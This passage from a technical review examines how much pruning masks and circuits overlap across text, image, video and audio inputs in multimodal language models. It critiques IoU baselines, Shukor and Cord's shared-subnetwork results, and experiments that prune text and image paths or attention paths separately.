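Given the floor and the ceiling, the overlap can be rescaled as (IoU − floor) / (ceiling − floor). If text and image masks at 50% sparsity have an IoU of 0.80, with a floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.95, the rescaled overlap is 0.25. Normalising the same IoU against random masks gives 0.70, which makes the sharing look much more extensive.

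### How the unit and the share kept change the answer

Research on text-only models shows that the measured overlap depends heavily on what researchers count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits, which are small sets of model parts that matter for one task, across five models and six text tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science exam questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani ranked the parts by an estimate of their effect on the answer and took the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that made the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

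When the parts were whole components (attention heads and entire feed-forward blocks), the circuits of two different tasks had a mean IoU of 0.56. When the parts were individual neurons, the IoU was at most 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. The size of the parts therefore affects whether tasks appear to share most of their circuits or to have separate ones.

The component and neuron results also differ in the relative size of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical component circuit contains about 23 of the model's 234 components, or 10%. The average neuron circuit contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or less than 1%, because few neurons reach the top 10% for half of the examples. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about 0.05 for components and 0.005 for neurons.

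Even a chance IoU of 0.05 is much too low for the components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 feed-forward blocks, but blocks make up 93.5% of its circuits. Two circuits that each contain 21 or 22 of the same 26 blocks must share most of them. From the set sizes that Li and Subramani list, we estimate that random circuits with this mix of heads and blocks would have an IoU of about 0.64, compared with a measured average of about 0.76. The normalised IoU is about 0.75 if we ignore component type and about 0.34 if we match it. In Llama-3.2-3B, where heads make up most of the circuits, the measured overlap of about 0.35 is roughly twice the type-matched chance level, so the sharing there is harder to dismiss as chance.

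The neuron results have the opposite problem because the circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge has about 173 neurons, while the circuits for the other tasks average about 2,570. Even if all 173 were shared, the IoU couldn't be higher than 0.07. On average, 63 of them are shared, compared with about two expected by chance. The IoU is therefore only 0.02, even though more than a third of the smaller circuit is shared. ARC Easy, the most closely related task, accounts for part of this overlap.

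Neurons also overlap much less than components within a single task. In the median case, 88.6% of the components that mattered for a single example also belonged to the circuit for its task, compared with 3.9% of the neurons. If two addition problems share few important neurons, a low neuron overlap between addition and Boolean logic is not surprising.

Li and Subramani also removed each circuit and measured the loss in accuracy. Removing a task's own component circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. The neuron circuits are therefore more specific to their tasks than the component circuits, whatever their exact IoU.

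The method of estimating importance affected the component circuits even more than the choice of task did. The results above use EAP-IG. For the same task and model, the component circuits found with EAP-IG and with another method, RelP, had an IoU of just 0.23, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under EAP-IG. The overlap also depended on the cutoff. Under RelP, the overlap between tasks was about 0.38 for components that were important in at least half of the examples, but almost zero for those important in every example.

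### How much a single task varies

Different wordings of the same task can also produce quite different circuits. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four text tasks by changing details such as the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. Each circuit contains the top 5% of edges, which are connections between two components, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.026.

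They also tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on the other, retaining about as much of the model's performance as that variant's own circuit. It did in both directions for 43 pairs (median IoU 0.54), in one direction for 86 (0.55) and in neither for 7 (0.45). So two circuits can overlap at 17 times the chance level and still not be interchangeable, and the IoU hardly distinguishes pairs that work in both directions from pairs that work in only one. The lower median in the last group is weak evidence because it comes from just seven pairs.

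In one of the tasks, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and the model has to say what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had an IoU of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an IoU of 0.41. The circuit for the first position retained 93% of the model's performance on questions about that position but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The questions differed only in which box they were about, so a study that found an IoU of 0.41 between text and images, using the same unit and cutoff, would have to rule out differences like this before attributing the result to modality.

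The mix of tasks in a sample matters for a similar reason. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of addition and box questions, 28% of its edges belonged to the circuits for both tasks, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. A set of weights "for text" may also combine sets for different tasks, and its overlap with a set "for images" will depend on which tasks each sample contains.

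### What a reported overlap needs to state

A reported overlap is interpretable only if it comes with:

- the unit (weight, neuron, head, block or edge), and whether the sets contain the units kept or removed;
- the size of each set, and whether the cutoff applies to each row, each layer or the whole model;
- the importance score, and the inputs and tokens used to compute it;
- the chance level for sets with the same sizes and the same mix of layers and component types;
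- the overlap with a magnitude-only mask, if the score includes weight size;
- the overlap between repeated samples of one modality, and the number of repeats.

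## What masks from text, images, video and audio have in common

Shukor and Cord made the first systematic comparison of masks from text, images, video and audio, and concluded that perceptual and text tokens "activate similar LLM weights". They measured how much the masks overlap, ran tasks with masks made for other tasks, and pruned a backbone to the weights that every mask kept. The overlaps look high but are hard to interpret without knowing the sparsity. The pruned backbone lost far more performance on some tasks than on others.

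Many of the models in the study are single-task models. Each has a frozen text backbone (OPT-6.7B, Llama 2-7B or Vicuna-v1.5-7B) and a small connector trained on one dataset. There are ten datasets:

- **Images:** COCO (captions), and VQAv2, GQA and OKVQA (questions)
- **Video:** MSR-VTT (captions), and MSRVTT-QA and MSVD-QA (questions)
- **Audio:** Audiocaps and Clotho (captions), and Clotho-AQA (questions)

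The other models are four versions of LLaVA-1.5, all built on Vicuna. Each has one connector trained on a mixture of image tasks, so they cover only images and text. Only the original has a fine-tuned backbone.

Shukor and Cord made Wanda masks at 30% and 50% sparsity. They did not use higher sparsity because removing more than half the weights severely reduced performance.

### How much the masks overlap

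Shukor and Cord don't state the sparsity for the overlaps they quote, so the table gives the normalised IoU for both possible values, 30% and 50%. The chance level is 0.54 at 30% sparsity and 0.33 at 50%.

| Masks compared | Models | IoU | Normalised, if 30% sparsity | Normalised, if 50% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA and VQAv2 (both images) | Single-task | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| GQA and Audiocaps (images and audio) | Single-task | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
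| GQA and COCO captions (images and text) | Single-task | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Images and text | LLaVA-1.5 versions | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Images and images | LLaVA-1.5 versions | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Text and text | LLaVA-1.5 versions | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The example pruning command in the published code, *(IMA) Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024), sets the sparsity to 30%, which is a reasonable guess, but the command could just as well have been written for a different experiment.

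The missing sparsity level matters most for LLaVA-1.5. An IoU of 0.60 means that the text and image masks have 75% of their weights in common. Two random masks would have 70% in common at 30% sparsity, and 50% at 50% sparsity. The claim of "similar weights" is therefore much weaker if the sparsity was 30% than if it was 50%, because the masks would overlap only slightly more than random ones.

The quoted figures are also examples rather than averages over all pairs. The three single-task values differ by only 0.02 to 0.04, which could be sampling noise.

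### Why two image datasets overlap so little

In the single-task models, the GQA mask overlaps nearly as much with an audio or text mask as with another image mask. Shukor and Cord note that overlap is similar within and across modalities, and take this as evidence of sharing. But the overlap between the two image masks, for GQA and VQAv2, is surprisingly low, since both datasets consist of questions about photographs and Shukor and Cord left the questions out when they made the masks. In LLaVA-1.5, masks from different image datasets had an IoU of about 0.95. Even if that figure is for 30% sparsity and the single-task figure is for 50%, the gap remains after normalisation, with values of 0.89 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.54 for the single-task models.

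The connector is probably the main reason the GQA and VQAv2 masks differ. Each single-task model has its own separately trained connector, and nothing in training makes two connectors put their signals on the same channels. Shukor and Cord also found that the norms of perceptual tokens rise considerably while the connector trains, and an uneven rise across channels would alter the mask.

If so, the baseline for comparing modalities is low. Finding that masks from images and audio are about as similar as masks from two sets of images means less when the masks from the two sets of images aren't very similar.

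LLaVA-1.5 is a better test because all its images pass through the same connector. Its masks overlap much less between images and text (0.60) than within text (0.87) or within images (0.95). On a scale where chance is 0 and the overlap within text is 1, the overlap between images and text is 0.19 if sparsity is 30%, or 0.50 if it is 50%. A stricter baseline based on weight size would probably lower both values. But text doesn't pass through the connector, so some of the gap between images and text could still come from the connector rather than from the content of the images.

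The results were similar in all four versions of LLaVA-1.5, so fine-tuning the backbone on images evidently didn't much change the overlap between the text and image masks. Most of that overlap must already be there when a text model first receives image tokens.

### The first layers

The paper's two descriptions of how the overlap changes with depth seem to contradict each other. The main text reports a high IoU in the first layers that increases towards the deeper ones. The appendix reports "a significant decrease in IoU" at the first layers for both the single-task models and LLaVA-1.5, though it also reports an increase with depth in the single-task models.

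Both descriptions would be correct if the overlap starts high, drops over the next few layers and then climbs again. The appendix may be describing this drop rather than a low starting point. Shukor and Cord's explanation in both places is that the first layers encode general features common to all modalities. This would account for a high overlap at the very start, but not for a drop.

A high starting value wouldn't be specific to multimodal inputs either. Kurz and colleagues found nearly identical masks for different languages in the first layer's query, key and value matrices. In the standard design, a normalisation step multiplies each channel of the input to these matrices by a learned factor. The factors are the same for every input, so, like weight size, they push all masks towards the same weights.

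The rise in deeper layers fits Shukor and Cord's view that representations become more abstract and closer to the text output. This evidence is indirect, though, because Wanda scores measure a signal's size, not its meaning.

### Running one task with another task's mask

Shukor and Cord tested whether the differences between masks matter by pruning a model trained on one dataset with a mask computed from another, at 30% sparsity. They first swapped masks between tasks within the same modality (image, video or audio), and the masks transferred very well. For example, image captioning with the OKVQA mask lost only about one point of CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The unpruned OPT model scores 132.8 on COCO.

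They then swapped masks across modalities with captioning as the only task, and included a mask computed from written captions alone. Performance again dropped only slightly in OPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna. A model could therefore describe photographs, video clips and sounds reasonably well with weights chosen only for their response to text. In the earlier test, OPT likewise performed about equally well whether the mask came from perceptual tokens, text tokens or both.

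Shukor and Cord also repeated the swaps with different encoders. CLIP learned to match images with captions, while MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images without any text. The masks transferred similarly with both, so the transfer doesn't depend on an encoder that already represents images in a way that resembles language.

These experiments are better evidence than the IoU because they measure what a model can still do. But 30% sparsity is a lenient test. If two masks at this sparsity have an IoU of 0.65, the borrowed mask lacks 21% of the weights in the task's own mask, or about 15% of all the weights. Many of those weights probably lie just above the cutoff, where removing them has little effect on performance. The borrowed mask also keeps the same number of other weights, some of which may serve the same function. When Shukor and Cord removed 50% of the weights, performance dropped.

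A mask based only on weight magnitude would be a useful comparison at 30% sparsity. If it also worked, successful transfer would mainly show that the backbone can work without 30% of its weights.

### A common subnetwork

Shukor and Cord went on to build one mask for every task, which they call the α-SubNet. They computed masks at 30% sparsity for many datasets in different modalities and kept a weight only if it was in all of them:

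M_α = M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ M_n

In OPT with CLIP encoders, this left 53% of the weights, or 47% sparsity.

The size of the α-SubNet sets a minimum for the overlap between any two of the masks used to build it. Each mask keeps 70% of the weights, and any two share at least the 53% common to all of them. Two masks therefore cover at most 70 + 70 − 53 = 87% of the weights, so their IoU is at least 53 / 87 = 0.61. Unlike the figures quoted earlier, this minimum is for a known sparsity, and it corresponds to a normalised IoU of 0.15. That is low, but the intersection of several masks is more informative than any single pair. Three random masks would have only 34% of the weights in common, and four would have 24%.

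If the masks were identical, 70% of the weights would have remained. About three quarters of the weights each mask keeps are therefore in the common subnetwork, and each weight in the remaining quarter is missing from at least one other mask.

The next table shows how OPT performed with the α-SubNet and with an ordinary Wanda mask made for each task. Caption scores are CIDEr and question scores are the percentage of exact matches.

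| Dataset | Type | Intact model | Task's own Wanda mask (50% sparsity) | α-SubNet (47% sparsity) | Share kept by α-SubNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Image captions | 132.8 | 126.8 | 106.8 | 80% |
| VQAv2 | Image questions | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 82% |
| OKVQA | Image questions | 33.0 | 24.7 | 17.7 | 54% |
| GQA | Image questions | 55.3 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 69% |
| MSR-VTT | Video captions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 38.4 | 66% |
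| MSRVTT-QA | Video questions | 38.8 | 33.8 | 29.8 | 77% |
| MSVD-QA | Video questions | 38.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | 80% |
| Audiocaps | Audio captions | 68.2 | 59.0 | 23.2 | 34% |
| Clotho | Audio captions | 35.7 | 31.8 | 8.5 | 24% |
| Clotho-AQA | Audio questions | 52.7 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 91% |

Shukor and Cord report that the α-SubNet keeps 68% of the average score, against 89% for the task-specific masks. They average the raw scores, so COCO counts for much more than the other datasets. Giving every dataset equal weight changes the figures only slightly, to 66% and 88%.

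A random mask at 47% sparsity scored zero on nearly everything, so it is a very easy baseline to beat. *Skipping Computations in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), a follow-up paper by Shukor and Cord, reports a stronger baseline that keeps the largest weights in each row at 50% sparsity. With this mask, OPT scored 19.7 on COCO and 2.3 on VQAv2, compared with 106.8 and 51.8 for the α-SubNet. Weight size alone therefore doesn't explain the common subnetwork. The different inputs must also have strong signals on some of the same channels, and OPT needs the weights applied to those channels. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study for shared weights.

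### What the audio losses suggest

The same table also contains the strongest evidence against Shukor and Cord's claim, made elsewhere in the paper, that the weights are "almost the same". On Audiocaps, the task's own mask keeps 86% of the original score and the α-SubNet keeps 34%. The α-SubNet has slightly more weights, so the number of weights can't explain the difference. It must lack some weights that rank in the top half of their rows for Audiocaps, and each of these missing weights ranks in the bottom 30% of its row for at least one of the intersected masks. Some weights evidently matter much more for describing sounds than for some other input.

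It isn't clear that they are audio weights in any general sense. The model kept 91% of its score on Clotho-AQA, where it answers questions about sounds, but only 24% on Clotho, where it describes them. Captions may be more fragile because the model has to generate more words, and each error can affect the next word. In the follow-up, Shukor and Cord found that OPT kept over 90% of its performance on questions when up to a third of its blocks were skipped, but only 15% to 25% could be skipped for captioning. A model can also answer some questions from their wording alone, and testing it without the audio would show how many.

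Length can't be the whole explanation, since captions for photographs kept 80% and captions for video 66%. OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, is another exception to the pattern of captions losing more than questions. Even with its own Wanda mask, it keeps only 75% of the original score. Li and colleagues saw a large drop on the same kind of question when they pruned LLaVA-NeXT, so the loss probably has more to do with stored knowledge than with images.

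A useful control would be to intersect the same number of masks from audio datasets alone. If audio captioning also collapsed with that subnetwork, intersecting masks would be the cause. If captioning still worked, the case for audio-specific weights would be much stronger.

The good results with borrowed masks are consistent with these losses because the two experiments remove different numbers of weights. A borrowed mask at 30% sparsity removes some of the weights that suit a task but leaves others that may compensate for them. The α-SubNet removes both groups because neither is in every mask.

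Shukor and Cord think modality-specific weights are more likely in LLaVA-1.5 and other large multitask models, where the measured overlap is lower, but their single-task results don't rule out such weights either. The masks share a large set of weights that OPT needs for all these inputs, but the weights outside this set are far from negligible for some tasks.

### Retraining the connector

All the results so far are for connectors trained with the intact backbone. In *Skipping Computations*, Shukor and Cord instead trained new connectors for backbones that had already lost 70% of their weights. They kept the pruned backbones frozen, so only the connectors could adapt.

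| Mask | COCO, original connector (47–50% sparsity) | VQAv2, original connector (47–50% sparsity) | COCO, new connector (70% sparsity) | VQAv2, new connector (70% sparsity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 111.4 | 33.6 |
| Weight size only | 19.7 | 2.3 | 131.4 | 57.7 |
| Wanda | 126.8 | 55.3 | 131.8 | 58.6 |
| α-SubNet | 106.8 | 51.8 | 132.1 | 56.8 |

With a new connector, the α-SubNet nearly matches the intact model's 132.8 on COCO. It also reaches 66.5 on Audiocaps, against the intact model's 68.2, although it has lost many more weights than the version that scored 23.2. So the weights missing from the common subnetwork were essential for the particular tokens that the original connector had learned to produce, not for describing sounds.

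The mask based on weight size does about equally well on both datasets, so sharing between modalities is not needed to explain this recovery. Even the random mask reaches 111.4 on COCO, better than the α-SubNet with its original connector. A trained connector can apparently work with whatever weights remain. It can also make up for missing layers. Skipping half of OPT's blocks for every token reduced the average over five datasets to 8.6% of the original, and training a new connector brought it back to 98.6%.

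The tasks probably don't need a backbone this large. A connector trained for the smaller OPT-2.7B scored 132.8 on COCO, the same as with OPT-6.7B, and 65.5 on Audiocaps. With so much spare capacity, many different sets of weights can support the same task, and a mask picks out only one of them.

### Video and newer models

The evidence on video masks comes mainly from the same two papers. Masks transferred well among the video tasks. The α-SubNet kept 66% of performance on MSR-VTT captions and 77% and 80% on the two sets of questions. These results fall between those for image and audio captioning and are close to those for image questions. With a new connector at 70% sparsity, the model recovered to 57.6 on MSR-VTT, compared with 58.2 originally, and recovered almost fully on MSVD-QA.

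But the backbone had little video to process, because a separate encoder analysed the frames and the connector reduced each clip to ten tokens. The encoder and connector could already have done much of the work of following movement over time. In a current model such as Qwen3-VL, the backbone has to relate the groups of frames itself. Weights that handle order and timing could matter more there, but we can't tell from the older masks whether they do.

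Later researchers don't seem to have repeated the IoU measurements on video or on newer backbones, and the closest results use other measures. Lee and colleagues pruned half the weights of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later model that accepts several images or a video, and tested it on eight benchmarks covering both. On average, their method, TAMP, retained 5.3 percentage points more of the original performance than Wanda did. One pruned backbone can therefore handle both kinds of input, and the choice of calibration tokens and layer quotas makes a noticeable difference. We can't infer much about overlap from this, since a single mask could keep some weights needed mostly for images and others needed mostly for video.

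Masks can also look very different when they come from comparing trained models. *Multi-Modality Expansion and Retention for LLMs through Parameter Merging and Decoupling* (2025) describes how to merge models for several modalities and then recover each one with a mask over the merged weight changes. The audio mask selects 2.2% of the parameters. The other 97.8% keep their values from the original text model, and audio performance is preserved. The mask is small because the audio model had changed little during training, not because audio uses only 2.2% of the weights, so the figure can't be meaningfully compared with an IoU of 0.67.

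*MWOP* (2026) gives a more direct comparison within LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but it counts attention heads. It uses a Taylor estimate to score the importance of each of the 784 heads for attention among visual tokens, between text and visual tokens, and among text tokens. It then selects the less important half of the heads for each kind of attention. If the three selections were unrelated, 25% of the heads in any one set would also be in the other two. The actual overlap was 28.8% for reading text in images, 32.1% for general tasks, 36.0% for locating objects and 49.5% for reasoning. A head that contributes little to attention among text tokens may therefore still matter for images, and how often this happens depends strongly on the task.

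## Pruning the text path and the image path separately

If a model performs worse after being pruned with a single mask, we can't tell from that alone whether pruning damaged its processing of images or of text. Similarly, a mask calibrated on images may hurt the model by removing weights used for either one. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving LLaVA-NeXT two copies of its weights.

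### One model with two copies

The method duplicates the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices in each block. Text tokens go through one copy, the text path, and image tokens go through the other, the image path. Text tokens can still attend to image tokens. The copies start out identical, so the model gives the same outputs as the original until pruning begins. Unlike weights trained separately for each modality, the two copies never learn anything different from each other.

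Li and colleagues then pruned one path with Wanda scores and left the other intact. They computed the channel norms on 128 pairs of images and captions, using the text tokens, the image tokens or both. This let them test which modality's processing suffers when weights are missing, and which calibration tokens are useful for identifying the weights it needs.

The table shows the share of the unpruned model's performance that remained after pruning, averaged over MMBench (a broad multiple-choice test), the ScienceQA questions that include images, and VizWiz. The last column shows the same average, calculated from Li and colleagues' scores for the ordinary model, where one mask covers all tokens.

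| Sparsity | Calibration tokens | Only text path pruned | Only image path pruned | Ordinary model pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Text | 98.3% | 100.3% | 98.1% |
| 50% | Mixed | 95.9% | 100.1% | 96.0% |
| 50% | Image | 94.3% | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| 60% | Text | 84.7% | 100.1% | – |
| 60% | Mixed | 65.0% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| 60% | Image | 50.9% | 99.3% | – |

Pruning only the text path does about as much damage as pruning the whole backbone. Nearly all the harm from ordinary Wanda pruning on these three tests therefore comes from worse processing of text tokens, even though every question is about an image.

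The averages slightly overstate how well the text path tolerates pruning. With text calibration at 50% sparsity, its VizWiz score rose from 57.7 to 62.9, and without VizWiz the average would be 93.2% rather than 98.3%. Image calibration at 60% sparsity cut the ScienceQA score from 73.3 to 11.1. These questions have at most five options, so random guessing would score at least 20. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is a failure of language more than of vision.

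The best calibration data also depends on the pruning method. Li and colleagues got the best results from text tokens when they pruned with Wanda, but from mixed calibration data when they pruned with SparseGPT. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, and those adjustments may benefit from every kind of token that the layer will process.

### Why text processing is more fragile

The model generates its answer from the text tokens. An image token can affect the answer only if a later text token attends to it, so much of the computation on image tokens doesn't affect the output. The last layer's updates to image tokens have no effect, because there is no later layer where text tokens can attend to them.

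In *ShortV*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze either the image tokens or the text tokens in one layer of LLaVA-1.5 at a time, so that their vectors passed through that layer unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In every layer, freezing the image tokens had less effect than freezing the text tokens.

Small errors matter less in image tokens too. In *MBQ*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculated how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each token. In the 13th block of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the average response per token was more than ten times larger for text tokens than for image tokens. But images usually have far more tokens. In *MWOP*'s tests of the same model, the average input had 3,215 image tokens and 19 text tokens. Errors in the image could therefore still have a large total effect if they all pushed in the same direction. Redundancy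 probably reduces this effect, since neighbouring patches carry much of the same information and unrelated errors partly cancel out.

The asymmetry also appears with other kinds of compression. *MoMoVL* (Lee and Lee, 2026) stored the weights of a mixture-of-experts model at very low precision. Giving extra precision to the experts that text tokens use most improved accuracy by up to 5% compared with giving it to those that image tokens use most.

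The text path needs a good mask because pruning damages it easily. Calibrating on text and image tokens together doesn't produce one, because the image tokens are far more numerous and dominate the channel norms. *SalQ-VLM* (2025) reports that the modality with more tokens can dominate calibration even when the average errors for text and images are similar.

### Whether text data find the weights that images need

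Li and colleagues conclude that text calibration already identifies most of the weights that are crucial for images. The strongest evidence is that the image path retained 100.1% of its performance when pruned to 60% sparsity with a mask made from text.

However, every mask worked on the image path. The mask made from images was the worst of the three, but by less than one percentage point, which is probably noise. Because all three masks worked, this test can't be used to determine which of them contains the right weights. On the text path, the text and image masks were far from interchangeable. At 60% sparsity, the image mask removes weights that are very important for processing text. The experiment is therefore better evidence for some specialisation on the text side than for shared weights on the image side.

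One reason the image path might tolerate any mask is that it does little in most layers. Yuan and colleagues froze the image tokens in 19 of the 32 layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and the model kept 99.0% of its average performance. It kept 96.7% when they froze the tokens in 24 layers. Text tokens could still attend to the image in those layers, but the feed-forward weights there were not applied to image tokens. If removing those weights altogether does so little harm, a mask that keeps 40% of them should do little harm too.

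Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) found something similar in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* by swapping tokens between layers. When they replaced the image tokens at a late layer with those from an earlier layer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote captions with nearly the same meaning. Doing the same with text tokens made the captions steadily worse as the gap between the layers grew.

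The image path still matters in some layers, though. In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off the feed-forward updates of image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and performance fell to 71.2%. Keeping the updates only in layers 5 to 11 (counting from 0) brought it back to 96.8%. *Streamline Without Sacrifice* (2025) also reports severe damage from skipping these updates in every layer. A text mask may well keep the right weights in the few layers that matter, but an average over the whole image path is a weak test of that.

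The choice of benchmarks is another problem, because MMBench and ScienceQA are multiple-choice and VizWiz answers are short. When *MWOP* applied ShortV to LLaVA-OneVision-7B without retraining, the model kept 98.3% of its performance on general questions and reasoning, but only 69.7% on reading text in images and locating objects. Pruning the image path could cause similar losses that Li and colleagues' three tests would miss. Ghosh and colleagues found that removing image tokens partway through the model hurt captioning much more than single-token answers. Removing the tokens is harsher than pruning, because the text tokens can no longer attend to them at all, but the result also suggests that short answers are a lenient test. *AdaVSkip* (2026) reports that the layers in which image tokens need processing vary between benchmarks and even between samples.

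A random mask on the image path would show how easy the test is. *MWOP* includes a similar control for neurons in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, after pruning some of the model's attention. Removing a random half of the neurons for image tokens alone preserved 83.1% of performance, while removing the half with the lowest importance scores caused almost no loss. The choice of neurons therefore matters for images, but much less than for text, where the two methods differed by 47 percentage points at the same pruning ratio. The importance scores came from the image tokens themselves, so the result doesn't show that scores from text data would have selected the same neurons.

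*MWOP* also tested whether one list of neurons could work for both text and images. One version of the model skipped the same neurons for text and image tokens, while the other skipped the same number for each but used separate lists. Separate lists worked better on general questions, reading text and locating objects, and their advantage grew as the model skipped more neurons. The two versions performed similarly on reasoning. The neurons that matter for text and images therefore differ enough to affect performance, at least when many are skipped.

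To test the claim about text calibration properly, researchers could prune the image path further, until the masks start to fail, and include a mask based only on weight size. If the weight-size mask also preserved the image path's performance, the success of the text mask would not be evidence of anything specific to text. The same control would be useful on the text path, where we don't know whether image calibration does better than weight size alone.

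### A pruning method based on the asymmetry

For practical pruning, it matters less why the image path is robust. Li and colleagues' method, ATV-Pruning, computes one ordinary mask for the shared backbone from all the text tokens and a few image tokens. It chooses the image tokens separately in each block:

1. It measures how much the block changes the direction of each image token's vector, using one minus the cosine similarity between the vector before and after the block.
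2. It averages this change over all image tokens to get s̄, a measure of how actively the block processes images.
3. For each example, it sets a budget of K = α × s̄ × n, rounded to a whole number, where n is the number of text tokens and α is a constant, usually 1.
4. It keeps the K image tokens that changed most, adds all the text tokens and computes the Wanda scores.

Text tokens don't benefit from the same selection. Leaving out the 10% of text tokens that changed least lowered the MMBench score by 1.4 points and the ScienceQA score by 1.7. *SlimVLM* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps every text token and filters the image tokens by how much attention they receive from text, until there are about as many image tokens as text tokens.

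The next table shows the average performance retained on nine benchmarks, or eight for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT | TAMP | ATV-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 50% | 88.4% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 60% | 64.5% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 60% | 77.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 60% | 78.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 86.4% |

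ATV-Pruning's gains over Wanda are large, but its gains over SparseGPT are mostly small, and SparseGPT was very slightly ahead on LLaVA-OneVision (88.2% against 88.1%). ATV-Pruning is much faster, taking 100 seconds on LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 666 for SparseGPT and 1,418 for TAMP.

About two thirds of the gain over Wanda at 50% sparsity comes from one benchmark, OK-VQA, where the score rose from 25.4 to 45.3. Its questions require outside knowledge, so better protection for text processing should help most there. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, the score fell from 64.0 to 62.8. This small loss fits the earlier result that leaving out image tokens slightly hurt LLaVA-NeXT's chart reading. Image data may be needed to find some of the weights for fine visual detail.

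Li and colleagues compared every kind of calibration on four benchmarks. Wanda kept 92.6% of the original performance when calibrated on all tokens, 95.9% on text tokens alone, and 96.8% on ATV-Pruning's selection. These results again suggest that the balance between text and images matters more than the choice of image tokens.

### Three kinds of attention in one head

The two-copy experiment can't separate everything that happens to an image. The image path's key and value matrices affect both how image tokens read one another and what text tokens read from them. *MWOP* separates these by dividing each attention head into three paths, using "path" in a narrower sense than before:

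- **Vision-to-vision (V2V):** image tokens read other image tokens.
- **Text-to-vision (T2V):** text tokens read image tokens.
- **Text-to-text (T2T):** text tokens read other text tokens.

The first word of each label names the attending tokens, so text-to-vision attention moves information from the image to the text. Liu and colleagues use the labels the same way. There is no fourth path, vision-to-text, because the image comes before the text and its tokens cannot attend to later ones.

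*MWOP* scores each path in each head with a first-order Taylor estimate. For one example, the score is:

|O · ∇L| / q

O is the path's contribution to the head's output, ∇L is the gradient of the model's error with respect to that output, and q is the number of query tokens. The dot product sums over all query tokens and head dimensions. The final score is averaged over the calibration examples and estimates how much the error would change if the path's contribution were removed.

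The low-scoring halves of the three paths share 29% to 50% of their heads, against 25% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, that is 0.05 for reading text in images, 0.09 for general questions, 0.15 for locating objects and 0.33 for reasoning. These values may be slightly too high, because they don't correct for layers in which several paths are unimportant. The important V2V heads are mostly in layers 9 to 17, and few heads matter for V2V beyond layer 19.

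Removing attention heads confirms that a head can matter for one path and not for another. *MWOP* compared removing 30% of the heads entirely with removing 30% of the heads from each path, chosen separately for each path. Both methods removed the same total amount of attention. On locating objects, the model kept 49.3% of its performance when heads were removed entirely and 95.3% when they were chosen separately for each path. On general questions, it kept 96.1% and 99.6%. The model was not retrained in either case.

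The tasks also depend on different paths. Performance on locating objects dropped sharply once more than 40% of the V2V paths were removed, but removing 70% of the T2V paths left over 90% of it intact. Performance on general questions held up after the loss of many paths of either kind. The T2V path still matters because it carries information from the image into the text. When Liu and colleagues blocked it in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, performance fell to 46.2%, but when they kept it in only eight layers, performance was 93.5%.

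With retraining, *MWOP* could remove 40% of the V2V paths, 60% of the T2V paths and 10% of the T2T paths from LLaVA-OneVision-7B with no average loss over 12 benchmarks. Removing the same share of each at random kept 89.4% of the original average performance, so the importance scores still helped even though retraining could repair some of the damage.

The ranking of heads for V2V attention hardly changes between tasks, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98. For T2T attention, the correlations range from 0.55 to 0.91, and reasoning differs most from the other tasks. The measured overlap between text and image heads could therefore vary considerably by task, mostly because different tasks rely on different text heads.

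## Finding neurons that respond to one modality or to several

When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector, its outgoing weights, to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers can ask which inputs activate a neuron, which words it makes more likely, and how much worse the model performs without it. Each question requires a different kind of score, and different neurons often score highest on each.

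### Three kinds of score

Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation, z, exceeds a cutoff, often zero. Measuring it takes one run of the model per input, and researchers can compute it separately for text, image and audio tokens. But a neuron can activate often without affecting the model's answer.

The contribution to an output word measures how far a neuron pushes the model towards that word:

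contribution = z × (w · u)

Here w is the neuron's outgoing weights and u is the vector the model uses to score the word. Ignoring the final rescaling step, if z is 2 and w · u is 1.5 for "heron", the neuron adds 3 to the raw score for "heron". This measures only the direct effect, so a neuron in layer 5 that works by activating neurons in layer 20 may have a contribution near zero.

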